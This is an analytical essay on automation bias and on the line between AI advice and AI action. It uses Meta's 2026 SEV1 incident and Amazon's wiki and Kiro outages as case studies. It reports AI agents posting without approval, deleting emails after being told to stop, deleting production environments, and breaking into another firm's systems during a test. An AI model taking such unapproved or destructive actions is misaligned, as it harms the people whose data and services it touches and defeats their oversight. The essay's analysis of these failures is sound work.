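# When people act on an AI agent's advice: reliability, automation bias and responsibility in engineering and security work

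## Advice, action and automation bias: the basic ideas

Software engineers and security analysts now ask AI systems many of their work questions, and often a person carries out the answer. For example, an engineer whose server has run out of disk space describes the problem to a language model and receives a one-line command meant to delete old log files. The engineer pastes the command into a terminal, the window used for typing commands, and presses Enter. If the command points at the wrong directory, the server loses data. The model only suggested the command, and the engineer ran it, perhaps without understanding much of it beyond its purpose.

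The command in this example is advice, meaning output that has no effect on a system until a person acts on it. An action is a step the AI takes that directly changes something outside the conversation, such as running a command or publishing a post. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that can take several steps towards a goal. An agent with access to the same server could measure disk usage, find the largest files and delete them while the engineer was away.

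Many agents stop before a step of that kind and show a permission prompt, which is a request for a person's approval. In practice, clicking "approve" under a proposed command is very close to pasting the same command into a terminal, because in both cases the protection is only as good as the person's reading of the command.

Restricting an AI to advice is therefore a safeguard only if people reject the wrong advice. The case of an engineer at Meta who followed an agent's forum post in March 2026 is one reason to doubt that they will. Psychologists were studying how well people reject wrong advice from cockpit and control-room equipment decades before language models existed.

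### Where a recommendation sits

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) argues that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, so it offers designers a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. The framework divides a task more finely than into advice and action. It has four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and implementing that action. A machine can do any amount of the work at each stage, from none to all.

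In the full-disk example, acquiring information means reading how much space each directory takes up. Analysis produces the diagnosis that one service has been writing far too many log entries. Selecting an action means choosing the deletion command, and implementing it means running that command. The first three stages count as advice and the last as action. An engineer who receives a finished command has handed over the choice of remedy, and often the diagnosis too, and only has to run the command. With only the diagnosis, the engineer still has to decide whether to delete the logs, move them to another disk or repair the service that writes them.

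It therefore matters at which stage people lose track of a task or become less able to do it themselves. Linda Onnasch and colleagues examined this in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation, where a higher degree means that the machine takes on later stages or does more of the work within a stage. Few of the experiments reported usable effect sizes, so the team ranked the conditions within each one and calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings that runs from −1 to +1. While the automation worked, performance rose with its degree (a tau of 0.51, from 16 experiments). When the automation failed and people had to do the task by hand, those who had used a higher degree of automation did worse (−0.34, from nine experiments). People's awareness of the state of the system also tended to decline as automation increased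 (−0.29, from 11), though four of those experiments found no effect and two found the opposite. Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls farther.

In six of the 18 experiments, the degree of automation crossed from analysing information to selecting an action, and the trade-off was much steeper. The degree of automation had a correlation of 0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that choosing an action helps people keep the situation in mind, so those who no longer choose are poorly prepared when the automation fails. If so, giving a recommendation is closer to taking an action than to reporting a fact. An engineer who is told "the disk is 97% full" still has to work out what to do, while one who is given a ready-made command only has to decide whether to object.

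The evidence for this is weaker than the figure of −0.90 suggests. Only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after a breakdown. Their values, −0.82 and −1.00, average to about −0.9, and both experiments came from members of the team that wrote the meta-analysis. The comparison was also one of several that the team tried only after it had the main results. Students were the participants in 14 of the 18 experiments. In these studies, a breakdown meant that the automation stopped working and people had to manage without it. That is different from seeing a wrong command on the screen that looks like all the right ones before it.

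Researchers dispute whether the trade-off appears among experts at all. Jamieson and Skraaning found no trade-off when they tested experienced operators on realistic control tasks in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, 2019). Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the study had not properly tested the prediction. In a separate exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the selection of the 18 studies was reasonable. They object more fundamentally that complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones, that their behaviour is emergent, and that experimental data are a poor basis for predicting how people will perform in complex ones.

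Running a large software service is more like running a power plant than doing a laboratory task, so this objection has some merit for engineers. The boundary between analysis and selection still seems a sensible place to look for problems, but the 18 experiments don't establish how much difficulty a skilled engineer would have there.

### Automation bias

More direct evidence concerns what people do when a machine's output is wrong and they have the means to notice. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount evidence against it. It leads to two kinds of mistake. A commission error is doing something wrong because the machine recommended it, such as running the faulty deletion command. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when an analyst overlooks an intrusion that set off no alert.

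Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both in an experiment published in 1999. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports the main results, and *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes what appears to be the same experiment in detail. Eighty students flew a simple simulator. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, which took continuous attention. Meanwhile, they watched a set of gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. There were 100 such events over eight trials, each lasting a little more than eight minutes.

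Half the students did this unaided. The other half also had an automated monitoring aid, which announced events and recommended the response. The experimenters told these students that the aid could miss events or give faulty directives, and that the gauges and the map were always right. On six of the 100 events the aid gave no prompt when it should have, and on another six it gave a directive that contradicted the instruments.

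Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%. Students without it missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. (The discussion in Skitka's report gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65%, but the reported average implies 59%.) Wrong directives led to more errors. Students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, about 65%. Only one student resisted all six, and 23% followed every one.

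The students followed the aid even though they underestimated its accuracy. They guessed that its directives were right 82% of the time, when the actual figure was 94%, so blind faith in the machine does not explain their errors well. Students who made many commission errors tended to agree that the aid allowed them to off-load responsibility for the task (a correlation of 0.66). Aviation Today lists several explanations that Skitka and her colleagues considered: people prefer the least mental effort, work less hard when they share a task, and defer to an apparent authority. A correlation from one questionnaire is not enough to distinguish between these explanations, but each could apply to people who know that the machine makes mistakes.

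In a second experiment, Skitka tested measures that might be expected to reduce these errors. Of 144 students, some worked alone and some with a co-pilot who shared the monitoring. Half of the crews saw the word "Verify" beside every directive. Neither the co-pilot nor the reminder made a measurable difference to omission or commission errors. Telling students in training that they must verify each directive did not help either. Commission errors did fall when the training explained what the two kinds of error are and how people come to make them, from 3.84 out of six after ordinary training to 2.59. Even these students followed more than two-fifths of the wrong directives, and they missed as many unannounced events as the others. The reminder is the measure most like a permission prompt, since it puts a request for care next to every recommendation. Its failure is modest evidence that permission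 prompts may not reduce these errors either, because the participants were students earning course credit and no real aircraft was at risk.

Automation bias affects professionals too. Aviation Today also describes a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a false warning of an engine fire appeared on a display much like that of a Boeing 747-400. Virtually all the pilots shut the engine down, although the experimenters had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators of fire were available. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without further signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. They had made a mistake by their own standard, which they did not need to be taught.

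Experience seems to reduce automation bias but not eliminate it. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with an AI assistant that researchers had set up to be wrong on some scans. On those scans, the accuracy of inexperienced and moderately experienced radiologists fell from around 80% to about 22%, while that of very experienced radiologists fell from nearly 80% to 45%.

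Most of this work predates language models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review with advisers from more than 30 countries, concludes that automation bias persists with newer AI tools, and that evidence of it in tasks done with generative AI has accumulated over the past year. The report cites medical diagnosis and writing, where a chatbot's suggestions shifted both the opinions people expressed in their texts and the opinions they held. It also describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. Participants corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, and those with a favourable attitude towards AI also corrected fewer.

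The effect of effort matters for engineering because rejecting a suggested command usually means working out a better one, while accepting it takes a keystroke. But annotation is much simpler work than repairing a server, and Bengio and colleagues write that the size and persistence of the bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and how far people are accountable for the outcome. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study from Georgetown University's CSET, traces the problem to the design of the system and the habits of the organisation as well as to the individual user. An error rate measured in a cockpit simulator is therefore not an estimate of how often a security analyst will go wrong. Bengio and colleagues also note that researchers have little access to records of how people use AI systems in practice.

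### When following the machine is reasonable

Following a machine's advice can still be reasonable. In Skitka's first experiment, the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for those without it. On the 88 events where the aid worked properly, they scored 83.03 against 71.85. By subtraction, they scored about 5.6 against 11.8 on the other twelve events, where the aid was silent or wrong. The aid thus added about eleven correct responses and removed about six, so it was worth having for anyone who cared only about the total.

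A student who only obeyed the aid would have scored 88. The students with the aid scored less than one point higher, even though they could also see flawless gauges. If they had done as well on the twelve difficult events as the students without an aid, they would have scored almost 95. They also didn't use the attention they saved to do better on the joystick task, where the two groups performed about equally well.

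Over-reliance is following the machine more often than its accuracy and the effort of checking justify. A bad outcome alone does not establish it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1% of suggested commands are wrong and that a two-minute check always reveals the fault. If a wrong command takes ten hours to repair, each check saves six minutes of repair work on average, and an engineer who skips it is over-relying. If the repair takes only an hour, the average saving is 36 seconds, and skipping the check is sensible. An engineer who does so will eventually run a wrong command and look careless, even though skipping the check was reasonable each time.

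Neither a low number of detected errors nor a long record of approvals without a refusal proves over-reliance. To judge that, one has to know how often the advice was wrong, how much effort a check would have taken and what was at stake. Organisations rarely know how often the advice was wrong, because their records leave out the errors that nobody noticed.

### Counting the harm that gets through

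A short formula keeps the quantities apart:

harmful actions = N × e × (1 − c)

Here N is the number of recommendations people receive, e is the share of them that are wrong, and c is the catch rate, the share of wrong or dangerous outputs that the person stops before they take effect. The product N × e is the number of wrong recommendations, and 1 − c is the fraction of those that take effect. The students in Skitka's study stopped about 2.1 of six wrong directives, a catch rate of 0.35.

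The formula counts every wrong recommendation that a person follows as one harmful action, whether the result is a misspelt label or a deleted database. It also covers only commission errors. Problems that the machine fails to flag need a separate calculation, which replaces N × e with the number of those problems and c with the share that people notice unaided.

Suppose a team receives 1,000 recommendations a year, of which 5% are wrong, and catches 60% of the wrong ones. Of the 50 wrong recommendations, 20 get through. The team then moves to a better model that is wrong only 2% of the time, but its members largely stop checking and the catch rate falls to 10%. Now 18 of the 20 wrong recommendations get through. Although the model makes 60% fewer mistakes, the number that get through falls by only 10%. If people had kept checking as before, eight would have got through.

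However careless people become, they cannot let through more wrong recommendations than the machine produces. So if N stays the same and the new error rate is no higher than the old e × (1 − c), here 5% × 0.4 = 2%, the change cannot increase the harm. But N may well rise, since people tend to ask more of a tool that works. With 3,000 recommendations a year, an error rate of 2% and a catch rate of 0.1, the team carries out 54 harmful actions, nearly three times as many as it did with the worse model.

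There are several reasons to expect c to fall as e falls. Each check takes the same effort but is less likely to find an error. On average, one recommendation in 20 is wrong when e is 5%, and one in 50 when it is 2%. Up to a point, a lower catch rate is therefore the reasonable reliance described above. Attention also drifts to other work. Parasuraman and Manzey's review of the experimental literature, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. Engineers ordinarily work under these conditions during an outage.

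Skill may decline too. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of working with it. Also, if a better model no longer makes blatant mistakes, the ones that remain are plausible, so c drops even among people who check as carefully as before.

The student experiment offers some evidence that expectations matter. Participants who thought that the aid had given many faulty directives followed fewer of them (a correlation of −0.44). But catching faulty directives may instead have led participants to remember more of them when they answered the questionnaire. The formula also doesn't require c and e to move together, since a team that checks every command by a fixed procedure could keep c steady while e falls. The catch rate has to come from observation, and researchers have since measured it among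 167 security analysts sorting suspected phishing emails and among developers answering a coding agent's permission prompts.

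## Meta, March 2026: an engineer follows an agent's forum post

The Meta incident had two points at which a person might have caught the error, though a single incident can't show how often people do. The news site The Information first reported it in March 2026, drawing on internal messages and an incident report. Meta's spokesperson Tracy Clayton then gave a statement to The Verge, whose article appears in full in the AI Incident Database as *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026). Most other coverage repeats one or both of these reports, so its agreement on the main facts adds little confirmation.

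### From question to exposure

A Meta employee posted a technical question on an internal discussion forum, and a software engineer asked an in-house AI agent to analyse it. Clayton described the agent as similar to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can carry out tasks on a user's behalf, and said it ran in a secure development environment. The agent then posted an answer on the forum. According to The Verge, the answer should have gone only to the engineer who requested it. The Information reported that this engineer had not approved the post.

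An employee then followed the advice, which was wrong. The Verge does not identify this person, but Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026), relaying The Information, says it was the employee who had asked the question. For almost two hours afterwards, Meta staff could see company and user data they were not authorised to see. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* says this lasted more than two hours. The exact day is not public, but The Tech Portal's *Rogue Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data to engineers* (2026), published on 19 March, places the incident in the previous week.

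Meta classed the incident as SEV1, the second-highest severity level on its scale for security incidents. The level does not indicate the cause, and the press coverage does not explain the criteria for SEV1.

Privacy Guides reports that, according to an employee who spoke to The Information, further security issues contributed to the incident's severity. But Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* states that Meta's internal report pointed to unspecified additional issues that led to the breach. If those issues only made the exposure larger, the wrong advice still started it. If they helped cause it, the same change might have done no harm on a better-protected system, and the employee who made it deserves less of the blame.

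Clayton said that "no user data was mishandled". Engadget adds that a source knew of no evidence that anyone had exploited the access or made the data public, though it suspects that Meta was simply lucky. Clayton's and the source's claims are both compatible with a high severity rating, which can reflect what people were able to see as well as what they did with it.

### Did the agent act?

The Information wrote that a "rogue AI agent" had triggered the alert by "taking action without approval that led to the exposure" of sensitive data. Clayton told The Verge that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question". The two descriptions differ mainly over whether the forum post counts as an action.

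Publishing the post was an action, whereas showing the answer only to the engineer who was using the agent would have been advice. The post changed what other employees could read and gave instructions to someone who had not consulted the agent. By saying "aside from", Clayton excludes the step in dispute. *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, a study of 253 reported incidents by Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), also treats unapproved publishing as an action. One of its categories covers high-impact actions for which a human process would require a confirmation or a limit, and its example is coding agents that pushed internal screenshots to public code repositories under employees' accounts.

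On the exposure, however, Clayton's account fits the sequence of events better. The agent did not alter anyone's access to data; an employee who was able to make that change made it. The Information's phrase "led to" is accurate, but it leaves out the employee's action, and a reader could easily think the agent itself had opened the data to other staff. Engadget goes further and counts the incident among those in which employees "have lost control over an AI agent". They lost control over where a piece of text appeared, but people still controlled the change to the system.

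Wang and colleagues warn that headline writers can blame an agent for a mistake that people made. In one example, an AI agent was reported to have deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. The Meta case is less clear-cut, because both an agent and a person acted wrongly. The study's definition of an agent incident requires that an agent's action through a tool caused harm. Whether the forum post qualifies depends on whether one counts harm that occurred only because somebody read the post and acted on it.

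Wang and colleagues test a reported cause by rebuilding the incident offline in two versions, one of which lacks only the blamed cause. If the harm is rarer in that version, the report was probably right. Nobody can do this for the Meta incident without knowing what the advice was, but the same comparison is possible on paper. If the employee had ignored the post, there would have been no exposure. If the agent had replied privately, the result would have depended on the engineer who was using it. Let *p* be the chance that this engineer would have passed the wrong answer on, and *f* the chance that the person who asked would have followed it:

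risk with the unapproved post = f

risk with a private reply = p × f

A private reply would have halved the risk if the engineer had a 50% chance of spotting the mistake, but it would have made no difference if the engineer had forwarded the answer unread. The Verge notes that it is unclear whether the engineer planned to post the answer at all.

The formula also assumes that the person who asked would trust a forwarded answer no more than one directly from a bot, which may be wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that people follow 50% of wrong answers from a bot but 70% of those a colleague has endorsed, and that colleagues forward 80% of the wrong answers they see. The private reply would then raise the risk from 50% to 56% (80% of 70%). The missing approval was a real failure, but it is unknown how much protection approval would have given.

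"Rogue" also suggests that the agent broke a rule, but no public account establishes that such a rule existed. The agent may have ignored an instruction to ask before posting. It could just as well have had permission to post in the forum and no instruction about when to do so, in which case whoever configured it is at fault.

The word fits an incident from the previous month better. Summer Yue, Meta's director of safety and alignment, had asked OpenClaw to look through her emails and recommend which to delete and which to archive. Privacy Guides reports that she told it to confirm before acting, but it began deleting emails and continued after she had told it several times to stop. Wang and colleagues describe what appears to be the same event. In their account, the agent lost the instruction to only suggest deletions when it compacted its context, which means it condensed the record of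 the conversation it was working from. It then deleted more than 200 emails itself, rather than recommending deletions for Yue to carry out.

### The case for human error

Clayton defended the agent partly on the grounds that nobody had mistaken it for a person. The post had a disclaimer in its footer, and Clayton said the employee's reply in the thread made clear that they knew they were dealing with a bot. Clayton's phrase "the employee interacting with the system" could mean the engineer who ran the agent, but the mention of a reply in the thread suggests it means the person who followed the advice. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* also mentions that the post was labelled as AI-generated.

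This rules out the explanation that the employee trusted the post because it seemed to come from a knowledgeable colleague, but it does little to show that they could have recognised the mistake. If every answer from the agent carries the same footer, the footer doesn't help a reader tell a wrong answer from a right one. The footer is much like the "Verify" reminder that failed to help Skitka's students.

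Clayton added that the incident would not have happened if the engineer who acted on the advice had "known better, or did other checks". Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* describes these comments as shifting the blame to human error. They do place the failure with one employee, who may be an example of what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone. It is odd to expect the engineer to have "known better" when they were probably following an answer to their own question, since people ask on a forum because they do not know.

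The point about other checks is stronger. Anyone who changes a system that holds user data has some duty to find out what the change will do, wherever the advice came from. But the strength of the criticism depends on which checks were available to the employee. If Meta's tools could have listed in a few seconds who would gain access, skipping that step was over-reliance. If the only way to find out was to make the change, the employee had little to go on except the advice.

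Clayton also argued that a human could have posted the same bad advice. That is true of the text itself, since engineers often give each other wrong answers. The Verge replied that a human might have done further testing and used more complete judgement before sharing the answer. This is speculation, but it identifies a real difference. A colleague who answers in a forum has to decide to post, and can instead try the solution first, add that they are not sure, or leave the question to someone who knows the system. In this case the agent posted first, so the engineer who might have made that decision never did.

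Comparing the two properly would require knowing how often the agent and employees each give wrong answers, and how often readers follow the answers from each. None of these figures is public, and neither is the number of questions the agent answers.

The comparison with a human colleague also weakens the case against the employee. If a colleague's ordinary mistake could have exposed the same data, then one wrong answer and one person's trust in it were enough to get past Meta's protections. A company with thousands of engineers has to expect that someone will trust a wrong answer. A second person's review of the change, or an automatic block on widening access to user data, would have worked equally well whether the bad advice came from a bot or a person.

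Nik Kairinos, who runs the AI safety company RAIDS AI, said in ITPro that the agent needed no privileged access to cause a breach, only a human who trusted its output. He has a commercial interest in the subject, and he slightly overstates the case, because the agent did need to be able to post in the forum. But his main point holds. Restricting the agent's access to data would not have helped, because the employee made the change with their own permissions. The secure development environment that Clayton mentioned did not help either, because the agent's advice left it as text.

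### What Meta has not disclosed

The most important missing detail is the advice itself. Without it, outsiders cannot tell whether the mistake was obvious or would have fooled a specialist. Meta also has not described the change the employee made, the system it affected or the checks available before it took effect. The Decoder describes a "chain reaction", so there may have been several steps between the advice and the exposure, and someone could have noticed the problem at each one. The nature of the additional security issues is also unknown.

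The Tech Portal notes that Meta has not disclosed how much data was involved, what kind it was or how many engineers gained access to it. It also reports, without giving a source, that Meta revoked the unintended permissions and reviewed its procedures for deploying agents. The review is the more interesting claim because, if true, it would mean that Meta saw a problem in how it had set up the agent as well as in what its employee did.

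Some accounts are more definite than the evidence allows. OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident*, an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, states without qualification that the agent "acted without approval". It also refers to "Meta's OpenClaw", although the tool was in-house and Clayton had only compared it to OpenClaw. The description in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* (2026) is suitably cautious, using "reportedly" and "allegedly" for the main claims.

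Meta appears to have published no findings since. It did promise a "full retrospective" of a different incident in August 2026, described in Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI model 'hacked' another company's systems during testing*. Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 broke into an unnamed company's systems during a cybersecurity test, after a configuration error gave it access to the public internet. The model carried out the intrusion itself, so no employee's judgement could be at issue.

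Paul (2026) later reported for Reuters, in *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI*, that Meta's leaders had drawn up a plan in January for AI to take over much of their employees' daily work, with smaller human teams overseeing the agents. Such a plan leaves fewer people to check more output. Meta cut 10% of its staff in May but called off planning for a second round of cuts in November.

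Engadget's *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan* gives some of the internal figures that Reuters obtained. Code changes to Meta's AI software platforms and infrastructure had risen by 220% in a year, while new or improved features that reached users had risen by 36%. Technical and security incidents had risen by 40%, and the time employees spent on them by 70%. If all these figures cover the same systems, incidents per code change fell by more than half, but total incidents rose because there were so many more changes. The article doesn't break the incidents down by cause, so it doesn't show how many began with an employee following an agent's advice.

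## Amazon: an incident after AI advice and an outage after AI action

Much of the argument over the Meta incident was about whether the agent had acted or only advised. Amazon had one incident of each kind within about three months. In December 2025, a coding agent reportedly deleted a live service's environment. In an incident that Amazon reviewed in March 2026, an engineer followed an AI tool's wrong answer. Amazon blamed user error both times.

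### An answer from an outdated page

On 10 March 2026, staff from Amazon's online shop discussed several recent outages at a weekly operations meeting. Amazon later said that the outages were unrelated and that only one involved an AI tool. In that case, an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon did not name the tool, the wiki page, the change the engineer made or the part of the shop that failed. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes the same sentence with "an agent" in place of "an AI tool". The tool may therefore have been able to do more than answer questions, but in this case a person carried out its advice.

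Assistants that answer from a company's own documents usually search for passages that resemble the question, then use a language model to write an answer from them. The search matches mostly on subject and wording, so an old page can easily rank above a recent one. Suppose an engineer asks whether it is safe to restart a payment server during the day. An old wiki page explains that a backup server takes over whenever the payment server stops, but the company has since removed the backup. The search returns this page, and the model uses it to write an answer telling the engineer that a restart is safe at any time.

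On the wiki, the engineer could have seen when the page was last edited, who wrote it and perhaps a colleague's comment that it was out of date. They would also have noticed that the author was describing the backup and had given no advice about daytime restarts. The AI's answer can omit all of this, and it reads just as fluently whether the page is a week old or five years old. A link to the page would provide some of the missing information, but only if the engineer opened it. Amazon has not said whether the answer included a link.

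Such errors are hard to catch because the advice makes sense for the system that the page describes. The reader has to know what has changed, which takes more than general programming skill. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports a similar near miss at the code review firm CodeRabbit, where an AI assistant wrote code that looked valid but rested on false assumptions about the firm's own system. David Loker, a vice president there, said the code would have taken down the database if the firm had released it.

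Until someone corrects the outdated page, every engineer who asks about the payment server may get the same wrong answer. A better model would not necessarily help, because the reasoning in the example is sound and only the premise is false. It is unclear whether Amazon's tool reasoned correctly from an outdated page or also misread it.

Some coverage connected this incident with a much larger one on 5 March, an outage of about six hours during which Amazon's customers had trouble checking out, seeing prices and opening their accounts. Rogelberg (2026), in *'Proceed with caution'*, reports that Amazon attributed the outage to "a software code deployment". The headline of Roytburg's article links the website crash to the old wiki, but Amazon has not said which outage the advice led to.

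### The Kiro outage

Kiro is an AI coding agent that Amazon launched in July 2025 and also sells to customers. In mid-December, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud-computing business, let Kiro change a system that customers use. Four people told the Financial Times that Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the service runs, and that the service was interrupted for 13 hours. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays their account and Amazon's reply. The interruption affected AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of two regions in mainland China.

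Amazon published its own account on 20 February 2026. It confirmed a "brief" interruption of Cost Explorer in one of its 39 regions, blamed a misconfigured role, and said no customer had contacted it about the problem. As TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out, Amazon neither confirmed nor denied the deletion. It also did not say how long the interruption lasted, so the reports of a deletion and a 13-hour outage depend on the newspaper's anonymous sources.

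A role here is a set of permissions that anyone working under it can use. According to the Financial Times, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave them that engineer's permissions. Amazon told the newspaper that the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected". An excessive permission can go unnoticed for years if the engineer never needs it, but an agent that tries different ways to complete a task may quickly use it.

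The engineer may have had a chance to stop the deletion. Amazon says that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before any action, and that users configure what it may do. But the company has not said whether Kiro showed a permission prompt before the deletion. The engineer may have turned the prompts off, or may have approved the deletion, with or without reading the request. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that the engineers had "let the AI agent resolve an issue without intervention", which suggests that they did not approve each step. If the engineer did approve the deletion, the outage is more like the wiki incident than it first appears, because in both cases a person accepted a wrong recommendation.

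A colleague's review might also have stopped it. The Financial Times reported that the engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require. After the outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers depend on. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that nobody should have that much access without peer review, "AI or not".

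Amazon's main defence was that the AI tool's involvement was a coincidence, because the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. Amazon is right about the permissions, since a careless engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment too. But the role only explains why the deletion was possible. If the newspaper's sources are correct, Kiro also selected deletion over a smaller repair. Its involvement was a coincidence only if an engineer working by hand would have been about as likely to delete the environment. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, which is weaker than evidence that they are equally common.

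In another case from Nolan's article, Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to update a website. He had made a small setup mistake on a new laptop, and the agent treated the live site as safe to delete. It destroyed the network, the services and a database with years of course data, which Grigorev later recovered with help from AWS. He wrote that he had over-relied on the agent, and that letting it carry out the changes from start to finish had removed the checks that should have prevented the deletion.

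### The dispute with the Financial Times

Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about which part of the company a second incident affected, not whether it happened. In February, the newspaper reported a second AWS outage, this one involving the coding assistant Amazon Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon. Landymore, in *Amazon's Blundering AI Caused Multiple AWS Outages*, quotes Amazon as saying that "in both instances, this was user error, not AI error". Amazon was referring to the Kiro outage and the earlier Q Developer event, and said this before the wiki incident became public.

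In March the argument turned to a document prepared for the shop's operations meeting. Roytburg reports that the Financial Times saw two versions. The earlier one listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter, but someone removed the reference before the meeting. Nolan credits CNBC with reporting the removal. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents discussed involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. It also complained that other outlets kept repeating false claims after the Financial Times had corrected some of its own.

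These accounts are partly compatible. Amazon was describing outages within a single week, while the deleted phrase referred to a trend over several months. "GenAI-assisted changes" also covers more than AI-written code. It includes changes an engineer makes by hand on an AI tool's advice, so the one incident that Amazon acknowledges would fit the phrase. The deletion does not show that Amazon was hiding something. A manager could have removed the phrase because it was embarrassing, or because the evidence did not support it.

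The Financial Times and Amazon also disagree about what Amazon asked of its engineers afterwards. The Financial Times reported that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the shop's infrastructure, wanted senior engineers to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. According to CNBC, Treadwell also wrote that the company would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the shop. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 critical systems, during which engineers must document each change and get two reviews before releasing it. If those reviews apply to every change, whether or not it involved AI, Amazon's denial can be accurate even though engineers who use AI now face more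 review.

There are reasons to doubt both accounts. The newspaper relied largely on employees it did not name. Amazon sells Kiro to other companies, so it has a commercial reason to attribute an outage to permissions rather than to the tool.

### What "user error" covers

The phrase "user error" does not distinguish between an incident's trigger, its causes and the extent of its damage. A trigger is the event that sets off the harm. A cause is any condition without which the harm would not have happened, and an incident usually has several. The extent of the damage, which engineers call the blast radius, depends on what the surrounding systems allow once something has gone wrong.

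| | Wiki incident | Kiro outage |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An engineer followed wrong advice | Kiro reportedly deleted an environment |
| Likely causes | An outdated page, the tool's answer, the engineer's trust in it | Kiro's choice of remedy, excessive permissions, no second approval |
| Extent | Broader than it should have been, according to Amazon; details not public | One service in one region, reportedly for 13 hours |
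| Changes afterwards | Updated internal guidance | Mandatory peer review for production access, staff training |

In its March statement, Amazon wrote that the cause of the wiki incident was "unrelated to AI" and that its systems had let a user error have too broad an impact. That explains why the error did so much damage, but not why the engineer made it. By Amazon's own account, the engineer was following an AI tool's advice. The company's best reply would be that the engineer could have read the same outdated page and made the same mistake. That is possible, but someone reading the page would have had a better chance of noticing its age.

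In the Kiro outage, "user error" meant that a role had too many permissions. Whoever set up the role made that mistake before Kiro began work, and may not have been the engineer who used the agent. The phrase therefore covers both an engineer who trusted a wrong answer and a person who granted too many permissions. Better sources and more checking would help engineers avoid trusting wrong answers, while excess permissions call for regular permission reviews.

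Amazon's managers also influenced how much its engineers relied on AI. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that they set a goal of 80% weekly use and tracked adoption closely. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that some employees ran agents on pointless tasks to climb an unofficial leaderboard, which Amazon shut down in May 2026. In October the company told engineers that work which does not benefit from AI "is a finding, not a failing", though it still considers usage figures informative. A usage target raises the number of AI answers people receive and can make checking them look like a lack of enthusiasm, even though it does not oblige anyone to accept a wrong answer.

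Peer review, Amazon's main remedy after the Kiro outage, adds a second chance to catch a mistake. If two people each independently stopped 35% of wrong steps, the rate for Skitka's students, together they would stop about 58%. But Skitka's co-pilots made no measurable difference, so that independence is doubtful. A software reviewer has some advantages over a co-pilot, because they look at the change separately and usually have no other task competing for their attention. They would probably question a request to delete a production environment. A change based on an old wiki page is harder to judge, because the reviewer may not know where the idea came from. An anonymous Amazon engineer told Nolan that people were becoming so reliant on AI that they had stopped reviewing code altogether, though this is only one person's account.

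Limiting the blast radius does not depend on anyone noticing the mistake, and it works whether the AI advised or acted. Multiplying the earlier formula for harmful actions by *d*, the average damage that each one does, gives the total damage:

total damage = N × e × (1 − c) × d

Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 wrong steps get past review in a year. Nineteen cause ten-minute outages and one causes a 13-hour outage, for a total of about 16 hours. If tighter permissions limited the worst outage to one hour, the total would fall to about four hours, even if reviewers caught no more mistakes. Better review alone would achieve the same reduction only if reviewers caught about three-quarters of the 20, assuming they caught large and small mistakes equally often.

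## The proposal to build AI that only answers

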